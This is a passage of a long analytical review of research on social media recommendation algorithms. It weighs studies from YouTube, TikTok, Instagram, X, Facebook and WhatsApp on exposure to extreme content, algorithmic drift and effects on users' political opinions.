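Budak and colleagues expect the American pattern to hold around the world but say that researchers still need to test this. They also expect people outside the US and Western Europe to see more false and extreme content, partly because platforms put less effort into moderation there. In 2020, only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the US. Facebook offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in 70.

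The most informative data come from India. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform of about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. TipTop resembles TikTok, and its feed depends very little on whom a user follows. To find posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted political posts rated as toxic by Perspective, Google's software for scoring abusive language.

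The average user with the normal feed saw 19 of these posts in a month, or about one in 13 of the 247 posts they saw. Users with the most exposure to toxic posts before the study saw 38, and those with the least saw 10. The top group therefore saw roughly four times as many as the bottom group, whereas most of the American YouTube panel watched nothing from extremist channels in five months.

The comparison is rough because group averages don't show the most extreme individuals, and software that scores abusive language will flag some posts that a person would not call extreme. Seeing a post in a feed is also weaker exposure than opening a video. Even so, Kalra's figures are the best reason to doubt that exposure to hateful content is rare for ordinary users everywhere.

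Messaging apps have no engagement-based ranking, so what people receive depends on their contacts and groups. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) used messages that 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 WhatsApp groups in 2023 and 2024. A fact-checker examined about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". Hate speech appeared in 49 groups and misinformation in 122.

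The share of groups that hate reaches could be 1% or more, because the fact-checker looked only at the most widely forwarded items from three months, out of more than five million messages, and donors shared only the groups they were comfortable sharing. The study also counts groups rather than people, and the median group had 104 members.

Other work on donated messages suggests that WhatsApp content varies by country and type of group. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) classed 19.6% of viral content as hate speech in India, 2.8% in Indonesia and 0.5% in Colombia. Caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups made up 13% of the Indian groups but carried a disproportionate share of the viral messages. In *Misinformation and Hate speech on WhatsApp*, a 2025 lecture on data from India and Brazil, Garimella also described misinformation as notably common in caste-based groups.

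### The case made in the *Nature* review

Budak and colleagues use much of the American evidence above to reject three common beliefs about harmful content online. Their case is stronger against some than others.

The review's claims about average exposure are its best supported. Untrustworthy sites made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic on average across the US, the UK, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet when television was included. Exposure was also concentrated, with less than 1% of Americans consuming 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. The review misreports one figure, which makes its case look slightly weaker than it is. It gives 6.7% as the untrustworthy share of political links that people saw on Twitter in 2016, but Grinberg and colleagues report 6.7% for links people posted and 5.0% for links they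 saw.

Second, they dispute the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for this exposure. They cite an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The ranked feed had shown people more content from politically like-minded sources but less from untrustworthy ones. They also cite the removal of Parler, a far-right social network that went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not fall noticeably, because they moved to similar sites.

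Budak and colleagues also doubt that social media is a main cause of polarization, because most of the evidence is correlational and better designs give mixed results. When researchers got Americans to leave Facebook for a time, their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other, did not measurably change, but their disagreement over policy issues shrank. In a similar study in Bosnia, people who left Facebook came to view other groups less favourably. Budak and colleagues are right that these results do not establish social media as a main cause of polarization, but the American study did find an effect on disagreement over policy.

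They conclude from this that platforms should answer for what happens "in the tails of the distribution", meaning among the heaviest consumers. They argue that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so harm is less likely to build up in someone who sees a false story now and then than in someone who sees them daily. In their view, measuring exposure among the heaviest consumers would help hold platforms accountable for the tools, including subscriptions, payments and group features, that let publishers of such material reach and profit from their audience.

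This proposal doesn't depend on heavy consumers having looked for the content. A company that pays an extremist channel and notifies its subscribers of each new video is helping the channel, however the subscribers first found it. The practical obstacle is that platforms hold most of the data needed to measure heavy consumption and rarely share it.

### Why concentration does not prove demand

The few people who see most misinformation may well be looking for it, but concentration alone cannot show that, although commentators often infer it. The Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* states that the people who see the most misinformation are "most amenable and go looking for it", and offers the 2016 Twitter study as an example.

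Almost all media use is concentrated. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 1% of panelists made 65.3% of visits to unreliable news pages, but 1% also made 43.2% of visits to reliable ones. Concentration alone therefore doesn't show that an audience is fringe or has unusual motives. The 22-point difference needs explaining, but the rest is roughly what one would expect of news reading in general. The strongest predictor of visiting unreliable pages was how much news of any kind a person read, so some of the heaviest visitors may be people who read a lot of news from all kinds of sources.

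An algorithm could also produce the pattern without any difference in users' tastes. Suppose 1,000 people have identical interests, and ten of them happen to click on a hateful video in their first week. If the system then fills those ten feeds with similar videos, 1% of users will account for nearly all views of hateful videos. Something like this may have happened in the TikTok audit. The test accounts had no preferences of their own, yet during passive scrolling, about 14% and 25% of the videos shown to two of the teenage accounts were harmful, well above the share for the other accounts.

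Kalra's experiment shows how much personalization can add to this concentration. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts in place of the personalized feed, while 6 million kept the normal one. Among users who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts, the number they saw fell by 49%, from 38 to about 19. Among those who had seen the fewest, it rose from 10 to 13. The first group therefore saw nearly four times as many toxic posts as the second with the algorithm, and about one and a half times as many without it.

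Part of that fall came from people using the app less. Those with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, so the toxic share of what they saw dropped by about a third. Kalra nevertheless explains the result mainly by users' existing tastes. People with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, which Kalra interprets as a sign that they were seeking such posts out. Users' tastes and the algorithm can both matter, since the algorithm had learned from these users' earlier behaviour and then gave them far more of the same.

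On WhatsApp, people can have concentrated exposure to extreme content for social reasons. Someone who joins a caste-based group to hear about weddings and local jobs may receive hateful messages there every day without wanting them.

To show that users sought the content, researchers need evidence of what people did before it reached them or after it stopped reaching them. Subscriptions are one example, and most views of extremist channels in the YouTube panel came from subscribers. Grinberg and colleagues similarly worked from the accounts people followed on Twitter, so the order in which Twitter ranked posts cannot have caused the concentration they found. However, a platform's suggestion may have led people to subscribe to a channel or follow an account. Searches are harder to attribute to a feed. The TikTok audit suggests that they matter, but it used scripted searches and cannot show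 how often real users make them.

The 2016 browsing data suggest that not all exposure is deliberate. Clinton supporters had little reason to look for untrustworthy conservative sites, but Guess and colleagues found that 45.7% of those who used Facebook most had visited one, compared with 16.5% of those who used it least. Heavy Facebook users may browse more in general, which would explain some of the difference. People had also been on Facebook shortly before 15.1% of visits to untrustworthy sites, compared with 5.9% of visits to ordinary news sites. Occasional visits like these could easily be accidental, even if the heaviest readers seek the sites out.

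The best evidence about those heavy readers is what they do when a platform stops supplying the material. Parler's users found other fringe sites, and the users most affected by Kalra's random feed reported spending more time on other apps. Earlier browsing data showed that people who watched far-right YouTube videos tended to visit far-right websites. Someone who follows this material from one service to another almost certainly wants it by then, but none of these studies observed how that interest began.

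## Do recommendations lead people to more extreme content than they would choose?

People who already watch a lot of far-right video on YouTube choose videos that are more partisan than the ones the site recommends to them, according to the most careful experiment. The evidence about other people and platforms is mixed. Automated TikTok accounts trained on conspiracy theories ended up with feeds full of cooking videos, while journalists and watchdogs who opened new Instagram accounts in 2026 had feeds full of hate within hours. What counts as choosing is also unclear, since people often respond to posts they would rather not have seen.

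### Early audits of YouTube

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out the best-known early audit, *Auditing radicalization pathways on YouTube* (2020). They started from a few known radical channels and, according to *AutoLike* (2025), found related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. They studied 349 channels, including mainstream media, the milder "alt-lite" and the white-nationalist "alt-right". Many people who had commented on the milder channels later commented on alt-right ones.

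The comments show that these people moved, but not why. A viewer might have followed a recommendation, a link on a forum, or a favourite host who appeared as a guest on another show. The researchers also traced recommendations from channel to channel and found routes to extremist material, but they did so without personalisation, so real viewers may have seen different recommendations.

In a 2023 audit of YouTube, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on videos with a particular political leaning, and recorded what YouTube recommended. The recommendations tended to lean the same way as the training videos.

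These results seem to conflict with the browsing panels, in which recommendations rarely led real people to anything more extreme. They differ partly because a sock puppet that accepts every recommendation shows where the system would take someone with no preferences, whereas real people ignore most of what they are offered. The sock puppets' training can also be unrealistic. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, object that Haroon's sock puppets watched far more extreme content than any real user does.

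They also point out that most audits have nothing to compare their results with. Suppose a third of the videos a sock puppet watches are highly partisan. If the kind of person it imitates would have picked such videos half the time, YouTube's recommendations reduced partisan viewing.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds for 18 automated accounts around the 2022 US midterm elections. The ranked feed leaned slightly further right for every group of accounts, but the politics of the people each account followed made more difference. The accounts never liked or posted anything. The researchers note that most Twitter users rarely post either. But even people who rarely post click and linger on posts, and the ranking responds to that.

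Audit results can also be fragile. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits, and many of the findings did not hold up. Small changes to the simulated users' interests or how often they liked videos could change the outcome. Data the researchers later obtained from TikTok suggested that its recommender may have ignored some of the simulated users' actions.

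### Bots that copy a real person

Studies of real users avoid artificial behaviour, but researchers cannot rerun a person's life to see what they would have watched under other conditions, a limitation discussed in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both methods. Their "counterfactual bots" work as follows:

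1. The researchers take a run of 120 videos that a real person watched.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, continues with the remaining 60 videos that the person watched.
4. The other three follow recommendations instead. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
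5. The researchers score the political slant of the last 60 videos and subtract each recommendation-following bot's score from the control's. They call the difference the user's preference.

A positive difference means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied.

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers used the histories of the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, on a scale with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and classed videos more than two standard deviations to the right of the average as far right.

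Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the sample, a figure that seems to count only histories with some news viewing. The researchers therefore included far more of them than a random draw would have. Their 125 "focal users" were 32 with almost entirely centrist viewing and 93 from the far-right group, including all 17 of the heaviest far-right viewers. Some people supplied more than one history, so the 125 are histories rather than distinct people.

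All three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. The estimated gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, or between a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so 20 more of these videos would widen it by about 0.04 to 0.06. The differences were small for centrist viewers.

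The gap did not change as the bots watched the last 60 videos, which counts against a gradual shift toward more extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found much the same pattern for far-left viewers. The pattern also held when the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three most-watched channels.

A second experiment tested what happens when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Each bot watched 30 videos from one of 44 far-right viewing histories, then switched to a centrist person's history. Within roughly 30 more videos, the bots' sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took even longer to change, but the sidebar changed just as quickly.

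### Does a viewing history show what someone prefers?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, since 2019, people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have if anything moderated what they watch. They describe those preferences as "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the system under study. But people in the panel used YouTube with its recommendations switched on, and YouTube had suggested some of the videos in their histories.

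*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes this problem as a causal chain in which each round of recommendations affects what people see and rate, and their ratings affect the next round. The ratings at every step reflect both people's true preferences and all the earlier recommendations.

If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far right, a bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10% of the time. A man drawn to such videos might choose one 50% of the time, and the control bot would repeat his choices. Researchers comparing the two bots would then conclude that he strongly preferred far-right videos and that the recommendations were moderate. But without those three recommendations, he might not have watched any far-right videos that evening.

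Real users seem to select in this way, judging by their clicks on recommendations beside extremist-channel videos in Chen and colleagues' panel. The bot experiment compares what a person watched with what YouTube offered on average. It does not compare YouTube with and without recommendations, so it cannot show how much extreme viewing they cause.

The difficulty is greater over longer periods. If recommendations introduced someone to far-right channels in 2018, their history in 2022 would show a strong taste for those channels, which would be counted in the experiment as entirely their own. The same problem arises on Twitter. Milli and colleagues acknowledge in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that ranking affects whom people follow, and so eventually changes even the chronological feed they used as a baseline.

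The experiment also relies on averages, which can hide an occasional extreme video. One far-right video with a score of 0.20 among 60 otherwise neutral videos would raise the average by only about 0.003. The result for centrist viewers therefore doesn't rule out the rare rabbit holes in Chen and colleagues' panel. The bots also got through several months' worth of desktop viewing in two or three days, so YouTube may have responded to them differently than it would to a person.

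Even so, the short-term result is hard to reconcile with a system that recommends increasingly extreme videos. A heavy far-right viewer who let YouTube choose the next 60 videos would, on average, get milder ones. The finding about lost interest is more secure because it depends on how recommendations respond to a change in viewing, not on where the original taste came from. But few people change their habits completely from one video to the next, and someone who still watches an occasional far-right video might keep getting far-right recommendations for longer.

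### TikTok accounts that also liked cooking

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts through US servers in September 2025 and January 2026. They assigned most of the accounts a position on flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Each of these accounts searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its position. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for 15 days.

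A language model judged each video from its description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's position, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It did the same with any cooking video, which the researchers used as a neutral comparison. It skipped everything else after a second or two.

The researchers had also built up an interest in cooking in half of these accounts before the audit began, and cooking soon dominated their feeds. The other half started with only the contested subject. Over the 15 days, the eight climate change accounts received only six videos on their subject in total, while the eight vaccine accounts received 126 and the eight flat-earth accounts received 735. Cooking eventually dominated in both the vaccine and flat-earth groups. Accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two vaccine videos.

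The eight accounts assigned to politics, by contrast, received 5,117 political videos, which outnumbered cooking videos throughout. Most of the political videos matched the side the account had started with, and the feeds did not drift toward either side. Another four accounts watched left-leaning and right-leaning videos equally. Their feeds shifted slightly to the left over nine days, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning videos) to 1 (only right-leaning videos). Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain this shift.

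This audit is mostly evidence against drift toward conspiracy theories. It provides much less information about extremism because its political labels recorded only left or right. An account could have gone from ordinary conservative videos to white-nationalist ones without any change in its score.

The accounts resembled real users in some ways, such as spending an hour a day on the app. But few people like and bookmark every video that interests them, and the shift toward cooking videos happened partly because the accounts were instructed to like them. A flat-earth believer who never watches recipe videos might have a very different feed. New accounts may also behave differently from old ones. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, acknowledges this limitation.

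Other TikTok audits have reached different conclusions. Pecher and colleagues cite one from the 2024 US election, which found that TikTok pushed right-leaning videos even to accounts trained on left-leaning ones. The platform, the news and the account design all differed between the two audits, so it isn't possible to tell which difference caused the disagreement.

### News recommendations in France

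In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, released in November 2026, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues examined what YouTube recommends to someone with no viewing history. But the data are from the French presidential campaign of January to April 2022. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, a bot with a fresh browser opened the "National News" section, picked a video at random and watched for about five minutes. It then let autoplay choose four more videos. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

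Among politicians' videos, those from the far left and far right were recommended much more often than those from the moderate left, the centre or the moderate right, each of which had fewer than 700 recommendations. But the paper's counts for the two extremes are inconsistent. It reports 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, which together are about twice the roughly 300,000 it reports for all creators native to YouTube, a category that includes the politicians. The sample sizes in its statistical models imply about 88,000 and 15,000, which are much lower but still far above the counts for the other groups.

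The imbalance was already present at the first step and increased only slightly over the next four, so this is more evidence of a lopsided starting point than of drift. The sources of the videos changed more clearly. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations for YouTube-native creators rose by 27.5%, while those for established news outlets fell by 28.6%.

The study also cannot show that the algorithm created the imbalance. Figeac and colleagues did not measure how many videos each party had published, and they acknowledge that the recommendations may partly reflect what was available. They also labelled only the 1,000 most recommended sources, so they did not count any moderate politicians outside that list. One of the "far-left" figures was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, then a leading presidential candidate. A new visitor who sees many of his speeches gets a skewed selection of politics,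 but not extreme content in the sense of hatred or calls for violence.

A person who opens YouTube in a private window and leaves it running might behave like these bots. But most regular viewers have a watch history, don't start from a random news video, and don't accept every autoplay choice. The study is most relevant to people's first minutes on the site.

### New accounts on Instagram and TikTok

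The most alarming evidence from 2026 comes from journalists and advocacy groups. In November, the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, published *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). Its researchers opened a new account that followed only Instagram's official one, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that the first result was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic.

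Harrison Dupré then repeated the exercise with a new Instagram account in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). The journalist searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", and found hateful memes among the travel videos and posts about Jewish culture. The journalist opened some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, but did not like any posts or follow any accounts. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. By the end of the day, the feed also included racial pseudoscience, misogyny and attacks on Muslims.

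Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that creating an account "to specifically engage with certain content" does not represent any genuine use. This is only partly right, because looking up synagogues is an ordinary thing to do, and the search results contained hateful posts before the account had shown any interest in them. But the feed's other changes came after the tester had opened such posts, which gave Instagram a reason to predict interest in more of them.

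People open hateful posts for many reasons, including curiosity, shock and the wish to report them. A teenager who has just joined Instagram might easily do what Harrison Dupré did. Someone with a ten-year-old account probably would not see the same change, because an hour of clicks would be a small part of their history. A tester could separate the effect of the searches from the effect of the clicks by running a second account that made the same searches but opened only the harmless results.

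In June, Israel National News' *New report* (2026) described another test, run by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. Instagram users who engaged with mainstream self-improvement content went on to see conspiracy theories and Nazi propaganda without looking for them. *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* (Benson, 2026) reports that the change took days. This is closer to the critics' story of an ordinary person drawn in from an unrelated interest. How well it fits that story depends on how the test users reacted to the first conspiracy videos, since pausing to watch them would also influence what Instagram showed them next.

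Swedish public radio ran a longer test on TikTok and Instagram. According to Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), reporters for the broadcaster's news programme P3 Nyheter created eight profiles based on typical young voters. They scrolled for several hours a day for months, from three places in Sweden, and analysed more than 10,000 posts. On TikTok, Nazi content and posts that romanticised violence appeared within minutes, although the reporters had not searched for anything political. The male profiles received much more political content than the female ones.

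TikTok objected that the sample was too small, and the reporters answered that 10,000 posts collected over a long period was plenty. That many posts can show that these feeds contained such material, but they came from only eight profiles, too few to estimate how many young Swedes would have a similar experience. Scoop also does not report what share of the posts were extreme. Several hours a day is heavy use, and someone who scrolls that much will see more of every kind of content.

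Together, these tests make it hard to argue that people see hateful content only if they look for it. They don't show how often people see it without looking, because the testers set out to find such cases and ran only a few accounts. The results may differ from those of the TikTok conspiracy audit because of the content studied as well as the method, since a platform can suppress vaccine misinformation effectively and still recommend videos that praise Nazi soldiers.

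### Engagement with unwanted posts

The bot experiment assumes that people preferred what they watched, and platforms make a similar assumption when they rank posts by predicted engagement. Two studies of X tested the platform's assumption by asking users about themselves.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

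Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. These political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Although participants liked the ranked political tweets less, Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

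The researchers then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranked feed. Someone with hostile views may sincerely ask for hostile content, so a feed based on stated wishes would not necessarily protect them from extreme material. Survey answers can also be misleading, because people may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

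Other work also finds a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that attract engagement and posts that a good feed should put first. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people re-rank their feeds by values they had selected, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement-based feed.

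In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this gap. They surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then rated which values appeared in posts from the accounts these users followed. For each user, the researchers compared three rankings of the values: how strongly the user held them, how common they were in those posts, and how much they increased X's likelihood of promoting a post to the "For You" feed.

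Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values they cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

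Replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A post with a 2% chance of an angry reply (an invented figure) would outrank one with a 40% chance of a like. Each angry reply would lead the system to predict more replies to similar posts and show the user more of what they had objected to.

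This could expose people to extreme content even if the browsing panels would not identify them as an audience for it. Someone who hates racism and argues with racists online could end up with a feed full of racist posts. The study measured values, not extremity, so it does not show how often this happens.

There is also less evidence for this mechanism than for the mismatch itself. The researchers analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, overstates the finding by claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the reactions in the study were likes and reposts, which generally went to content that agreed with people's values.

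Someone with inside knowledge has supported the explanation, however. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quoted the response. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. The previous month, X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The weights that X published that August also reduced the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

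That paper nevertheless treats replies as a sign of careful thought, because they take more effort than likes. To limit misinformation, it proposes holding back a post until the system predicts that it will get enough replies or quotations. In the election tweets it analysed, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts from low-credibility sources, compared with 46% for high-credibility ones. The proposal might work against false stories that people share without thinking, but if Epstein and colleagues are right about angry replies, it could also favour posts that people reply to because they hate them.

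## Do algorithmic feeds change the opinions of ordinary users?

Algorithmic feeds sometimes change ordinary users' opinions by small amounts. In 2023, X users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became slightly more conservative on policy and current events, but users who switched the other way did not change. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and a YouTube-like site mostly found no effect on opinions. Two experiments that altered how much hostile or constructive material people saw changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. These shifts were all in mainstream opinions or feelings, and none of these experiments found ordinary users adopting extremist views.

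### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the one that Budak and colleagues cite, which compared Facebook and Instagram users randomly assigned to chronological or ranked feeds for three months.

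People switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Because the feed improved in some ways and worsened in others, any effects on opinion could have partly cancelled out.

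After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, or political knowledge. They were also about equally likely to vote. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes the paper's conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects" on polarization in individuals. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said more narrowly in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes. Their claim does not cover any effects from years of earlier use.

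A second experiment from the same project changed which sources people saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For the treatment group, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, which cut the share of such posts from about 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The results did not vary significantly with people's ideology or with how much like-minded content they had seen before.

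Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

Meta could not block publication, but it was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer. A separate limitation of the design was that people with chronological feeds still had friends with ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence which posts those friends saw and shared.

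### Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on video recommendations, for which Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans in 2021, 2022 and 2024. An early draft reported three experiments. The total recruited includes people the researchers later excluded for taking part more than once or not engaging with the videos. In the first three experiments, they analysed data from 6,044 of the 7,851 people they recruited.

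The first three experiments, one on gun control and two on the minimum wage, compared slanted and balanced recommendations, as the draft did. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version, two did. People with strong views always started with a video that agreed with them, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative video at random. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the issue a week before the session and immediately after it.

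The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. The researchers found only two significant effects on policy views, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

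The fourth experiment directly tested the "rabbit hole" hypothesis that increasingly extreme videos change viewers' opinions. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones, but moderates moved slightly toward whichever side they were assigned to watch.

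Some moderates in the earlier experiments also moved toward the side of their opening video, so the surveys could detect persuasion when it occurred. The difference between the two recommendation systems had little effect, but the systems differed in only one recommendation in four, and moderates who received balanced recommendations still saw plenty of videos from one side. The experiment therefore does not show that the videos were unpersuasive, or how a feed with no opposing views would affect opinions.

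The sessions were brief, but long for this kind of research. The median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade was 101 seconds. The recommendations came from YouTube but were not personalized to each participant's viewing history, and personalized ones might have been more persuasive.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested a longer exposure on YouTube itself in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They asked 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month. The extension recorded normal use for a week. Then, for one group, it played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for two weeks, so that YouTube would treat these users as interested in news. YouTube then recommended more news to them, and they watched more of it. But their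 beliefs, affective polarization and support for democratic norms did not measurably change, whether or not they were strong partisans.

This study tested the effect of adding balanced news, so it provides little evidence about what more partisan recommendations would do over a month. It again shows that recommendations can change viewing habits without any detectable change in opinion.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

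The Facebook and Instagram study only tested what happened when people stopped using the algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the switch in both directions. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, "For you", that reordered those posts and added posts from accounts they did not follow. The researchers, who worked independently of X, recruited active American users through YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks that summer. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

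Before the experiment, 76% of participants (about 3,760 people) used X's default algorithmic feed, and 24% (about 1,200) used the chronological one. The researchers asked a random half of each group to switch to the other feed, so the study tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

The main result comes from an index of questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no significant effect. The switch-off experiment had three times as many participants, so too little data probably doesn't explain the difference.

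The individual questions show how large the shift was:

| View at the end of the study | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
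| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with views much like those of people who had used it all along, as would be expected if the long-term users had already gone through a similar shift. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so their opinions may have differed for other reasons.

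Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. Turning the algorithm on did increase people's engagement with X, by 0.14 standard deviations. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and adjusting for those who had not changed the results very little.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

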